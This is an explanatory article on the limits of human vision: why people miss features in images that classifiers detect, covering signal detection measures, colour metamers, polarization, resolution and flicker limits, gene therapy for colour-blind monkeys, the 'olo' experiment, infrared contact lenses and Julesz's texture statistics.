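# Limits of human vision and the visual features that machines detect but people cannot see or name

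## What it would mean for a visual feature to be inaccessible to humans

Human vision registers only part of the light that reaches the eye, and people can report only part of what their vision registers. Computer programs that analyse images have different limits, so they sometimes use information that people miss. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a well-known example. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to identify a patient's sex from such photographs. It was 86.5% accurate, although eye specialists knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists looked at a male and a female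 retina side by side and tried to pick the male one. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, however, the same ophthalmologists scored 65.9%, so at least part of the difference had been visible all along and they had not known how to use it. The eye cannot detect other information at all. Between these extremes, a person can lose a feature, meaning a measurable property of an image, at several points.

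### Five cases

The *never sensed* case covers information to which the eye's receptor cells do not respond. A television remote control sends commands as flashes of infrared light, which people cannot see but many phone cameras can detect. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains that an infrared photon carries too little energy to change the shape of a light-absorbing molecule, which is the first step in seeing. To place a feature in this case, a researcher must show that the receptors respond identically whether or not the feature is present. Behaviour alone cannot show this, because a person who misses a feature may have lost the information at any later stage.

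Information *discarded after sensing* gets past the receptors but is lost later. A reader who keeps looking at the first word of a headline cannot make out the middle letters of a long word further along. If one of those letters is printed alone at the same spot and size, the reader can name it without moving their eyes. The eye resolves the letter in both cases, so the loss among neighbouring letters must happen at a later stage of visual processing. Evidence for this kind of loss must therefore show that a difference between two images appears in the responses of the retina or the early visual areas of the brain, and that observers still cannot tell the images apart.

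Showing that someone's visual system *processed a stimulus without awareness* requires evidence that the stimulus affected behaviour or brain activity, and a test showing that the observer was unaware of it at the time and not merely reluctant to report seeing it. For example, a walker deep in conversation may step onto a kerb at the right moment and a second later have no sense of having seen it. The kerb guided the foot, but this is weak evidence of processing without awareness, because the walker may have seen the kerb and forgotten it.

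Many people have looked at the FedEx logo for years without noticing the white arrow between the "E" and the "x", and few can stop noticing it once somebody mentions it. The arrow was *overlooked but visible once pointed out*. Researchers can test for this case by asking people the same question about the same kind of images before and after explaining the feature. A classic example is sexing day-old chicks, a job with a reputation for requiring long experience. Delavari and colleagues recount that the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar identified one simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices. The cue had been hard to find but was easy to apply, and the novices soon performed about as well as professional sexers with many years of experience.

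The remaining features are *seen but unnamed*. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe that face well enough for a stranger to do the same. We can test for such features by giving one person's description to another. If the first person reliably tells two things apart and the second, using only the description, cannot, then the description leaves out something the first person sees.

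### Accessible to whom, and with what help

A feature can belong to different cases for different people. Two lights that look identical to a colour-blind observer may look quite different to someone else, and even among people with normal colour vision, receptors vary enough that some lights match for one person but not another. Training can also change which case a feature belongs to, as the ophthalmologists' second score shows, and general expertise is a poor substitute for the right training. Delavari and colleagues gave the same test and lesson to 31 people with no experience of retinal images, whose scores rose from 52.0% to 66.2%, level with the specialists both before and after the lesson.

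Instruments do the most to extend which visual features people can access. Fu and colleagues built a device that converts infrared light into visible light. The wavelength of the infrared light determines the colour a person sees, and its intensity determines the brightness. A person looking through it can learn about infrared light without any change in what their eyes can sense.

The baseline for calling a feature inaccessible is unaided sight, meaning what a person with ordinary vision, wearing glasses if needed, can see in an image on a page or screen from a normal distance. Magnifying the image or boosting its contrast counts as help. The camera that took the picture does not, because the question is what people can see in the picture. If the camera counted as help, every feature of a retinal photograph would be inaccessible, since nobody can see the inside of a living eye without equipment.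 Training is a separate variable, and anyone who claims that people cannot see a feature should say whether anyone has tried to teach them to see it.

### Measuring what people can see

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures perception by relating controlled stimuli to people's responses. Its most familiar quantity is the *threshold*, the weakest stimulus or smallest difference that an observer can detect. As a faint light gets brighter, observers detect it on a gradually rising share of trials, so experimenters choose a success rate, often 75% correct when there are two possible answers, and define the threshold as the brightness that produces it.

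Asking people whether they saw anything can give a badly misleading threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) discusses experiments in which people seemed to have higher thresholds for swear words than for neutral words. One somewhat Freudian interpretation was that perception protects people from unpleasant stimuli. But the difference may have been in what people were willing to report, not in what they perceived. They did not expect swear words in a laboratory and would have been embarrassed to report one that was not there, so they may have waited until they were surer.

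Signal detection theory separates the two. The experimenter presents a signal on some trials and nothing, or only noise, on the others, and the observer answers yes or no. A yes on a signal trial is a hit; a yes on a noise trial is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of internal evidence, which varies even when the stimulus stays the same, because nerve cells are noisy and attention wanders. Over many trials the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the one for signal trials further to the right. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, the *criterion*. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is the *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

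d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the hit rate is 0.9332 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3085, which give z-values of 1.5 and −0.5 and a d′ of 2. A d′ of 0 would mean the observer cannot distinguish signal from noise at all.

Now keep the two curves where they are and make the observer more cautious:

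| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (the worked example) | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 |
| Cautious | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Very cautious | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2 |

The very cautious observer denies seeing the signal on 84 of every 100 trials that contain it, yet is exactly as sensitive to it as the lenient observer. So "I saw nothing" is weak evidence that a person perceived nothing. However, the formula isolates sensitivity only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion.

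A *forced-choice test* avoids the criterion. The observer is given two or more options, one of which is the signal, and must choose the signal even when unsure. Because the observer only compares the options with each other, willingness to say yes doesn't affect the result. The share of correct answers therefore measures sensitivity directly, provided that the observer has no standing preference for, say, the left-hand picture. Guessing gives 50% correct answers with two options and 33% with three.

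Scores near chance are hard to interpret. A person who guesses on 100 pairs will get anywhere from about 40 to 60 right, so one person's 55 is weak evidence of ability. Averaging over a group narrows the range, but the ophthalmologists' 51.6% is still compatible with both pure guessing and a true average as high as 54%. More fundamentally, a forced choice between categories measures whether people can use a feature, and they may fail at that even when they see the feature perfectly well. Any two retinas differ in many visible ways, so the specialists could surely have told the two photographs apart, but they did not know which differences go with sex.

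The *metamer* test is a better way to find out whether people can see a feature at all. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. The term comes from colour science, where different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, but it applies to any kind of difference. An experimenter might show three images, two of them the same, and ask for the odd one out. Observers can do this without naming the difference or knowing what it means. If they stay at chance over enough trials, whatever distinguishes the images is inaccessible to them under those viewing conditions. Metamers also provide a strict test of theories of vision. A researcher who thinks the visual system keeps only certain measurements of an image can compute two images that match on those measurements and differ in everything else. If people see a difference, the visual system keeps more than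 the researcher thought. If they see none, the information could have been lost in the receptors or at any later stage, and only evidence about the receptors' responses can show whether it was never sensed or was discarded after sensing.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns images to categories. Most classifiers relevant to this subject are neural networks, which take in an image as a grid of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category.

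Training sets the weights. The researcher supplies many images labeled with the right answers, and a procedure repeatedly compares the network's scores with these labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the misfit, usually using a small random batch of images each time. *Learning from small data*, another study of sex in retinal photographs, describes training in essentially this way. Nobody has to specify what to measure. In older methods, researchers chose the measurements themselves, such as the angles of the retinal blood vessels, and the program only combined them. In a neural network, units that track useful properties of the image develop during training because they reduce the misfit. People also call these units features.

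So a network can rely on a property of images that no person has ever described, and a good score does not show what that property is. Any pattern that correlates with the label will help the network reduce its error during training, even if the pattern is an artefact. For example, if one camera happened to photograph more men than women, the network could use the traces that camera leaves in its images to predict sex. High accuracy on new images from the same source shows that the pixels contain information about the label, but further work is needed to find out whether that information concerns the thing in the picture.

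The usual score for a classifier with two categories is the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, so the AUC, like d′, is meant to measure sensitivity alone. It is also the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the AUC equals the proportion correct in a forced choice between two alternatives, which allows people and programs to be compared on the same scale. The observer in their worked example has a d′ of 2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. The network that Korot and colleagues trained reached 0.93, and the ophthalmologists' 51.6% amounts to an AUC of about 0.52. The comparison is rough because the network and the ophthalmologists worked on different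 photographs, but no plausible difference between the photographs would explain a gap of that size.

### Whether people can know what they cannot see

A feature that people cannot perceive, whatever their training, may still be one they can know about. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, an article about consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) distinguishes *perceptual closure*, the inability to perceive a property, from *cognitive closure*. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. McGinn takes it as plain that every species is perceptually closed to some properties, at least without instruments, and that these properties are still real.

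In the kind of mind that David Hume described, every idea copies an earlier sense impression, so such a mind could form no concept of something it cannot perceive, such as an atom. McGinn argues that human minds can form such concepts because people make hypotheses about things they do not observe. McGinn did think that humans can neither perceive nor conceive of whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, but that conclusion rests on further arguments that are specific to consciousness and do not apply to patterns in images.

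Thomas Nagel's argument about bats is a reason for pessimism about knowing another creature's experience, but not about understanding visual features. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, and Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, holds that people can study how the sonar works in any detail they like without learning what it is like to perceive by it. Human imagination draws on human experience, which contains nothing of the right kind. Nagel writes that a Martian scientist with no sense of sight could still understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena, because they can be studied from more than one point of view. The same is true of a visual feature, which is a measurable property of an image. The experience of a creature that perceives the feature directly remains out of reach. For example, someone who uses an infrared converter sees familiar colours that stand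 for infrared, and is no closer to knowing how infrared would look to an animal with receptors for it.

People can have some access to a property without being able to perceive it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn's arguments show at most that people could never intuitively grasp the true theory of consciousness. People might still be able to produce the theory and use it to represent the facts correctly. Whether or not this is true of consciousness, it could be true of visual features. A feature might be a formula over thousands of pixels that a researcher can write down and test on new images but that nobody can picture. Such a formula would be enough for an automated diagnosis, but it would not help a doctor who wants to check the diagnosis by eye.

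People also infer what they cannot see from what they can, often without any theory. The roughness of a table top is too fine for the eye to resolve, but it visibly blurs reflections in the surface. Sawayama (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Seeing invisible material from visible image features*. Sawayama trained a pair of networks to find what visible image patterns have in common with detail too fine to resolve, and used the result to give visible images the "style" of particular invisible ones. Participants could pick out the target style among others. When they later viewed the fine detail from a distance at which they could resolve it, they detected the target styles there too, although they had never seen that detail before.

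## Light and detail that the eye does not register

In daylight, people see with their cones, receptor cells that respond to wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The edges of this band are gradual, so published figures vary. *Upconversion nanoparticles doped optical lens* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives 380 to 780. Infrared lies beyond the long-wave edge, and its photons carry too little energy to trigger the cones. Ultraviolet lies beyond the short-wave edge. Its photons have more than enough energy, but the lens of the eye absorbs most of them before they reach the retina. Even within the band, the cones register only a small part of what distinguishes one light from another.

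### Three numbers for every colour

People with normal colour vision have short-wave, middle-wave and long-wave cones. Each type absorbs a broad range of wavelengths, some more readily than others. A cone responds in the same way to every photon it absorbs, whatever the wavelength. A single cone therefore cannot distinguish a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well from a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. As *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains, colour vision depends on nerve cells that compare the activity of different cone types.

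A little algebra shows how much this arrangement leaves out. Suppose a researcher measures the power of a light every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. The result is a list of 31 numbers, p. Each cone type has its own list of 31 sensitivities, and its response is the sum of the powers, each multiplied by the sensitivity at that wavelength. If the three lists of sensitivities form the rows of a table S, then the cone responses are

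c = S·p

where c contains just three numbers. Mathematicians call this kind of operation a projection. A shadow is a familiar example: it reduces a solid object to a flat outline, and differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow.

Different lights can produce the same responses in the eye's cones. For example, in a made-up eye with two cone types, cone A has sensitivities of 3, 2 and 0 to three wavelengths, and cone B has sensitivities of 0, 2 and 3.

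| | Power at the three wavelengths | Cone A | Cone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First light | 1, 4, 1 | 3 + 8 + 0 = 11 | 0 + 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Second light | 3, 1, 3 | 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 | 0 + 2 + 9 = 11 |

This eye cannot tell the two lights apart, although the first is strongest at the middle wavelength and the second is strongest at the two ends. Changing the first light into the second adds 2 at each end and removes 3 from the middle. Only multiples of this change leave both cones' responses the same, so the invisible changes have one dimension, which is the number of wavelengths (three) minus the number of cones (two).

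The same subtraction works for the human eye. A change d in the spectrum is invisible if S·d = 0, which is three equations, one for each cone type, with 31 unknowns. None of the three sensitivity curves is a mixture of the other two, so each equation removes one degree of freedom. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum of a light without changing the response of any cone, and every combination of them is invisible too. The only restriction is that the resulting light cannot have negative power at any wavelength.

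Two lights with different spectra that produce the same cone responses are colour metamers, and the eye never senses the difference between them. Colour screens depend on metamers. A screen mixes red, green and blue light to produce the same cone responses as an object would, although the spectrum of the mixture may differ greatly from the object's.

The fraction 28/31 depends on the sampling interval, so it does not measure how much of the information in a spectrum the eye misses. Sampling every 5 nanometres would give 61 numbers and 58 invisible dimensions for the same eye. In practice, the loss depends on how much real spectra differ along the invisible dimensions. Most natural surfaces have smooth spectra, which leaves less room for hidden differences.

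### How often colours match by accident

Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, photographed 50 urban and rural scenes in Portugal with a camera that recorded 33 wavelength bands at every pixel. They picked 3,000 random points in each scene, or about 4.5 million pairs, and calculated how the points would look under the bluish light of the north sky and the reddish light of a setting sun. A pair counted as metameric if its colours matched under one light and visibly differed under the other. Between one in a million and one in ten thousand pairs qualified, depending on how large a difference they required.

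Those figures are low mainly because two random points rarely match. Of the pairs that did match under the first light, between 1% and 10% stopped matching under the second, which is often enough to mislead someone who judges materials by colour. This count leaves out the metamers that still matched after the light changed. They were also physically different, since no two points had identical spectra, though some probably differed only by a little dirt or weathering.

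Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, used photographs of 18 outdoor scenes taken from one minute to more than four hours apart. Between 6% and over 60% of the pairs that initially matched later failed to match. Metamerism probably explains few of these failures, because the colour of daylight changes little for most of the day, whereas shadows had moved and the sun was striking surfaces at new angles. The newer figures are therefore good evidence that a colour match is a poor guide to material, but they reveal little about how much spectral information the cones miss.

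People missing one of the three cone types confuse far more pairs of surfaces by color. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color* simulated surfaces at various tilts in real lighting and found that people with all three types could not tell apart about 6 pairs in 100,000, compared with 85 to 131 for people with two, depending on which type was missing. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision* calculates that wearing a different color filter over each eye reduces the number of metamers, lights with different spectra that look the same, because two lights must then match through both filters.

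### Polarization

Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In direct sunlight the vibrations have no preferred orientation, but scattering in the sky or reflection from water can favour one, which makes the light partly polarized. Many animals use polarization to navigate or to find water. Humans can see it faintly, although they have no receptors for it.

People can see an effect of polarized light because the central retina contains a yellow pigment that absorbs blue light. The pigment's molecules are arranged in an orderly way around the centre of gaze, so they absorb more polarized blue light in some places than in others. This produces Haidinger's brush, a faint yellow and blue pattern like two crossed bow ties. A white area on a liquid-crystal screen is a good place to look for it. The pattern fades within about five seconds, but tilting the head brings it back.

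Temple, McGregor and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving polarization with the naked eye*, measured how strongly polarized light must be for people to see Haidinger's brush. They asked people whether stripes on a modified screen were horizontal or vertical. The stripes differed in polarization but not perceptibly in brightness or colour. Four of the 27 recruits did not get through the training. The other 23 needed 56% polarization on average, though individual thresholds ranged from 23% to 87%. *Celestial polarization patterns sufficient for Viking navigation with the naked eye* reports that polarization in a clear sky can reach 75% at right angles to the sun, so most people should be able to find the brush there.

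The pigment turns polarization, which the cones cannot sense directly, into a difference in colour, which they can. Most people overlook this difference until somebody tells them about it.

### Fine detail and faint contrast

Vision scientists measure fine detail by counting how many cycles of a striped pattern, each a light bar and a dark bar, fit into one degree of the visual field. A degree is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. The finest stripes a screen can show are one pixel wide, so the smallest cycle takes two pixels.

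Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a screen on rails towards or away from 18 observers, who had to say which of two intervals contained stripes. Because they had to choose, caution about reporting stripes could not lower their scores. For black and white stripes at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels, or 47 cycles, per degree, well above the 60 pixels per degree that standard "20/20" eyesight implies. A 2024 iPad Pro held 35 centimetres from the face shows 65 pixels per degree. The limit was 89 pixels per degree for red and green stripes, and only 53 for yellow and violet ones. Ten degrees from the centre of gaze, the black and white limit was 2.3 times lower and the two colour limits were almost five times lower.

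The eye's optics and the spacing of its cones both limit the detail a person can see. Diffraction at the pupil, imperfections of the lens and scattering inside the eye all blur the image. The cones then sample it at separate points, and resolving a striped pattern takes at least two cones per cycle, one for the light bar and one for the dark. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, take the spacing of cones at the very centre of the retina to be 0.4 minutes of arc, or 150 cones per degree. Cones at that spacing could resolve about 75 cycles per degree. The measured average is well below that, which suggests that blur, rather than cone spacing, sets the limit at the centre.

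Four degrees from the centre of gaze, the cones are four times as far apart as at the centre, so they can accurately sample only up to about 19 cycles per degree. Finer stripes may vanish or appear as a false, coarser pattern, much as a striped shirt produces ripples on television. When the false pattern appears, the observer detects the stripes but misperceives their form, because the cones respond identically to the fine stripes and to some coarser ones. These patterns are also metamers, but spatial ones rather than colour ones.

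Stripes can also be invisible because they are faint. Their contrast is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts divided by the sum, so bars with brightnesses of 51 and 49 have a contrast of 2%. Sensitivity to contrast is 1 divided by the lowest contrast that a person can detect. Someone who can just detect 1% has a sensitivity of 100. The *contrast sensitivity function* shows how this number depends on the fineness of the pattern. In daylight it usually peaks at a few cycles per degree and falls off on both sides. Ashraf and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the fine side:

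log(sensitivity) = log(s₀) − k(1 + h·e)·f

Here f is the number of cycles per degree, e is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and s₀, k and h are constants that depend on the colours of the stripes. At a given distance from the centre, each extra cycle per degree divides sensitivity by the same factor, and this factor grows with distance.

The fall on the coarse side needs another explanation, because blur does not harm broad, gradual shading. Many cells in the retina and brain respond to differences between neighbouring regions and only weakly to slow changes, so the visual system discards some information about gradual shading after sensing it. By contrast, if two pixels in an image file differ by one grey level out of 256, a computer program receives that difference exactly, whether it belongs to a fine texture or to a gradual shadow across the whole picture.

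### Flicker

A light that flashes fast enough looks steady. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 and found that this happened at about 50 flashes per second on average, with individual thresholds ranging from 34 to 61. When some participants repeated the test on other days, differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variation. However, the participants only said whether the light looked steady, so some of the spread may reflect how readily each person called it steady, which could be as stable from day to day as the speed of their eyes.

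The fastest flicker a person can see depends on the light's brightness, size and position in the visual field. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* gives a usual limit of 50 to 90 flashes per second but mentions reports of visible flicker at 500. The suggested explanation is that when the eyes move rapidly across the edges of an image, successive flashes land on different parts of the retina, so a change that is too fast to see becomes a pattern in space. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* collected limits for 81 other species, from 6.7 flashes per second for the cane toad to 400 for the black fire beetle.

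### Whether the limit is in the eye or the brain

The cones respond identically to colour metamers, so that loss occurs in the eye. The other limits are harder to locate. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* attributes the flicker limit to the receptors, whose responses to successive flashes merge into one constant signal. But researchers have also recorded brain responses to patterns too fast or too fine for people to see, so the receptors cannot account for all of the loss. Ashraf and colleagues measured vision from the screen to the observer's answer and did not try to divide the loss between optics, retina and brain.

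Even if the eye could be made to detect what it now misses, the brain might be unable to use the new signal. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered permanently lose much of the vision in that eye, and results like this led many scientists to expect that an adult brain could not use a kind of signal it had never received. An experiment on colour-blind monkeys tested that expectation.

### A third cone pigment for colour-blind monkeys

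Male squirrel monkeys have only two cone pigments and confuse certain reds and greens with grey. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) injected a virus behind the retinas of adult males. The virus carried the human gene for the long-wave pigment, and about 15% to 36% of the middle-wave cones then made that pigment as well as their own. In the algebra above, the treatment added a third row to S, which reduces the dimensions of invisible change from 29 to 28 when the spectrum is sampled at 31 points.

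The researchers had trained two monkeys to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones and touch it for a drop of juice. The patch could appear in any of three positions, and the dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find it only by its colour. For more than a year before treatment, both monkeys failed to find the patch when it was a particular blue-green or a particular red-violet. They began to succeed about 20 weeks after the injections, when the new pigment had become plentiful, though they still needed colours roughly three times as saturated as a female with three natural pigments did. Their improvement lasted more than two years. Untreated males continued to fail.

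A change in the cones' sensitivity could have moved the monkeys' blind spot for colour to a slightly different hue and left them as colour-blind as before. To rule this out, Mancuso and colleagues tested more hues across the range where the blind spot could have gone, and the monkeys passed on all of them. They could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet. Two animals is a small sample, but the before-and-after difference was large and hard to explain in any other way. At least for this ability, the monkeys had lacked only the pigment, and their adult brains could use the new signal almost as soon as it arrived.

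Mancuso and colleagues say that their experiment cannot show whether the monkeys had new sensations of red and green. They suggest that the new signals may have used nerve circuits that already compared blue with yellow. If so, the monkeys might conceivably see the new differences as variations on colours they already knew.

*Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, found no effective treatment yet for red–green colour blindness in people. The closest human evidence concerns achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones do not work from birth. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, two of four treated children showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual areas of the brain. This supports the idea that the brain can use cone signals that arrive late, although the therapy was meant to restore ordinary vision, not extend it.

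### Olo

Fong and colleagues changed which cones the light reached without altering the pigments. The sensitivity curve of the middle-wave cones lies between the other two and overlaps both, so any natural light that stimulates these cones also stimulates others. Some combinations of the three cone responses therefore never occur in ordinary vision. To produce one of these combinations, the researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five people and classified them by type. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared light and aimed laser pulses at the middle-wave cones, from a system that delivers 100,000 pulses per second. The subjects saw a square, just under one degree across, in an extraordinarily saturated blue-green that the researchers named "olo".

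Light of a single wavelength has the most saturated colours that ordinary vision allows. Subjects could match olo with such light only after diluting olo with white. On randomly interleaved control trials, the researchers aimed the pulses two cones off target, and the subjects saw only the laser's ordinary colour. Three of the five subjects were also authors of the study, but this matters less because none of the subjects knew which trials were controls. An estimated two-thirds of the light that cones absorbed went to neighbours of the intended cone, so olo might look even more saturated if the targeting were perfect.

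Researchers disagree about whether olo is a new colour. Ren Ng, who co-authored the study, told the BBC that seeing olo is like seeing red after a lifetime of pale pinks, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*. In Gonville and Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon argues that olo is a very saturated teal rather than a new hue, and that someone had probably seen it before. Looking at blue-green light after the eye has adapted to the complementary colour may have a similar effect.

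On either view, olo extends a familiar kind of experience. The brain still receives three cone responses, in an unusual ratio, so colour vision has gained no new dimension. Viewers also learn nothing new about the world from seeing olo. Fong and colleagues could make people see orange, yellow, green or blue-green with a single green laser, depending on which cones they hit.

With this method, people may still be able to answer the question that the monkeys could not. Fong and colleagues propose stimulating some of a person's cones as if they contained a different pigment. A colour-blind person might then receive the signals of three cone types, or a person with normal vision the signals of four, and could describe what they saw.

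### Contact lenses for infrared

In 2025 a team led by the neuroscientist Tian Xue described contact lenses that make near-infrared light visible. Dumé (2025), in *New contact lenses allow wearers to see in the near-infrared*, explains that the lenses contain nanoparticles about 45 nanometres across, which absorb infrared photons and emit visible ones. A visible photon has more energy than an infrared one, so a particle must combine the energy of at least two infrared photons to emit it. Wearers could detect Morse code-like flashes of infrared and tell which direction the light came from. They saw the flashes more clearly with their eyes closed, probably because infrared passes through eyelids better than visible light does.

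Another version turned three infrared wavelengths, 808, 980 and 1,532 nanometres, into green, blue and red respectively. People needed a separate wearable system, which held the material in flat lenses, to distinguish shapes such as an S from an O. The particles also need fairly bright infrared, which came from LEDs in these experiments, so the contact lenses are unlikely to make a dark landscape visible.

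The lenses give people new information through familiar sensations, as did the converter that Fu and colleagues built. They also create new confusions, since a wearer could mistake a source at 1,532 nanometres for an ordinary red light. Adding the three infrared wavelengths to the 31 samples of the visible band gives 34 numbers, but the eye still has only three cone types, so 31 dimensions of change are invisible with or without the lenses. The lenses only change which differences are invisible. That may be very useful to a rescue worker looking for an infrared beacon, but only a further independent measurement, like the one the monkeys gained, can reduce the number of invisible dimensions.

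### Seeing by inference

The eye's receptors may miss a difference in one view but register it in another, as when two fabrics that match in a shop look different in daylight. Within a single view, people can sometimes infer a difference they cannot see from what they do see, as Sawayama's participants did. Computer graphics programs do the reverse when they calculate a material's visible gloss from a statistical description of bumps much too small to see, in order to make surfaces look realistic.

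People can sometimes infer detail that the eye does not register from visible properties that vary with it. This inference reveals only the general character of the detail. For example, a person may correctly judge that a surface is rough without knowing where any single bump is. If a fine pattern is unrelated to everything a person can see in an image, they cannot discover it by looking at the image.

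## Image differences that the visual system discards

The retina has more than a hundred million receptors, but only about a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. The eye therefore starts summarising the image, and the brain continues. Vision scientists often study this process with *textures*, patterns such as gravel or woven cloth whose details vary from place to place while the overall look stays the same. People recognise gravel without tracking where each stone lies, so their visual systems must rely on some summary. Two stretches of gravel with the same summary should look alike at a glance, even though the eye registers every stone.

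### Statistics of a small grid

An *image statistic* is a number that summarises how often some arrangement of light and dark occurs in an image. This grid has 25 cells:

```
□ ■ ■ □ □
■ □ □ ■ ■
■ □ □ ■ ■
□ ■ ■ □ □
□ ■ ■ □ □
```

*First-order* statistics describe single cells. Here, 13 cells are white and 12 are black. *Second-order* statistics describe pairs of cells at a fixed distance and direction. Of the 20 pairs of horizontal neighbours, 10 match in colour, as do 10 of the 20 vertical pairs and 8 of the 16 pairs in each diagonal direction. *Higher-order* statistics describe groups of three or more cells. For example, the top two cells and the bottom left cell of each 2×2 block form a triple, and 8 of the 16 such triples contain an even number of black cells.

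Coin flips would produce similar counts, about half in each case. But all sixteen 2×2 blocks in this grid contain an even number of black cells (none, two or four). Coin flips would produce a grid like that only once in 65,536 tries, on average.

### Julesz's conjecture and the even texture

Béla Julesz, who studied vision at Bell Laboratories, conjectured that people cannot tell apart two textures with the same second-order statistics unless they examine them piece by piece. Such textures have the same statistics for single cells and for all pairs of cells. The conjecture was plausible because second-order statistics determine how much contrast a texture has at each fineness and orientation, so a mechanism that measures only contrast cannot distinguish textures that share them.

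Researchers eventually found counterexamples. In 1978 Julesz himself, with Edgar Gilbert and Jonathan Victor, described the "even" texture (the grid above is a small sample). A coin flip sets the colour of each cell in the top row and the left column. Every other cell then takes the colour that gives the two-by-two block it completes an even number of black cells. As a result, each row is either a copy of the top row or its negative.

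Some algebra shows how closely this texture matches random noise. Score white as +1 and black as −1. Each cell's score is then r × c, where r is a coin flip that the whole row shares and c is one that the whole column shares. When we multiply the scores of several cells, any flip that appears twice cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Two different cells always leave at least one flip uncancelled, so their product is +1 as often as −1 and averages zero. Three cells contribute three row flips, which cannot all cancel in pairs, so their product averages zero too. It follows that every possible colouring of any three cells is equally likely, exactly as in noise. The match ends with four cells at the corners of a rectangle:

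r₁c₁ × r₁c₂ × r₂c₁ × r₂c₂ = 1

Every flip appears twice, so the product is always 1, whereas in noise it averages zero.

People can easily tell an even texture from noise at a glance, although Julesz's conjecture implies that they should not be able to. Noise looks like television static, while an even texture has large rectangles and long straight edges.

Julesz replaced the conjecture with another theory in 1981. According to *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, he proposed that people tell textures apart at a glance by how many small elements of each kind the textures contain. He called these elements textons, and they include elongated blobs of a certain width and orientation.

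### How well people see the even texture

Victor, Chubb and Conte (2005), in *Interaction of luminance and higher-order statistics in texture discrimination*, measured sensitivity to this fourth-order statistic by varying the share of even blocks. Four practised observers saw a 64×64 grid for 160 milliseconds and had to say which of four places held a strip of different texture, so guessing would give 25% correct. They reached about 72% when the share of even blocks differed from one half by 18 to 32 percentage points, depending on the observer and the arrangement. When the strip differed from its surroundings only in lightness, they needed a difference of 6 to 9 points in the share of white cells to reach the same accuracy.

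People make poor use of the information in these textures. Observers were nearly perfect when about 90% of the blocks in a strip of 1,024 cells were even. Victor and colleagues calculated that an area of three or four cells would in principle have held enough information for the choice, which puts human efficiency at about 0.3%. An ideal observer could make the same choice from a strip in which only 52.6% of the blocks were even, a texture that people can hardly distinguish from noise even when they study it.

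They could still find the difference by counting. A 64×64 grid contains 3,969 overlapping blocks, of which about 2,088 would be even, compared with 1,985 in noise. That excess is more than three times the standard deviation of the count. The cells were easy to see, since each was about 11 minutes of arc wide, some 17 times the width of the finest pixels that Ashraf and colleagues' observers could resolve. The visual system registers every cell but makes almost no use of this small excess.

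The loss and the remaining sensitivity probably both arise in the brain. Victor and colleagues cite recordings in which neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, responded to this fourth-order statistic, but neurons in the relay between the retina and the cortex did not.

### Which statistics people are sensitive to

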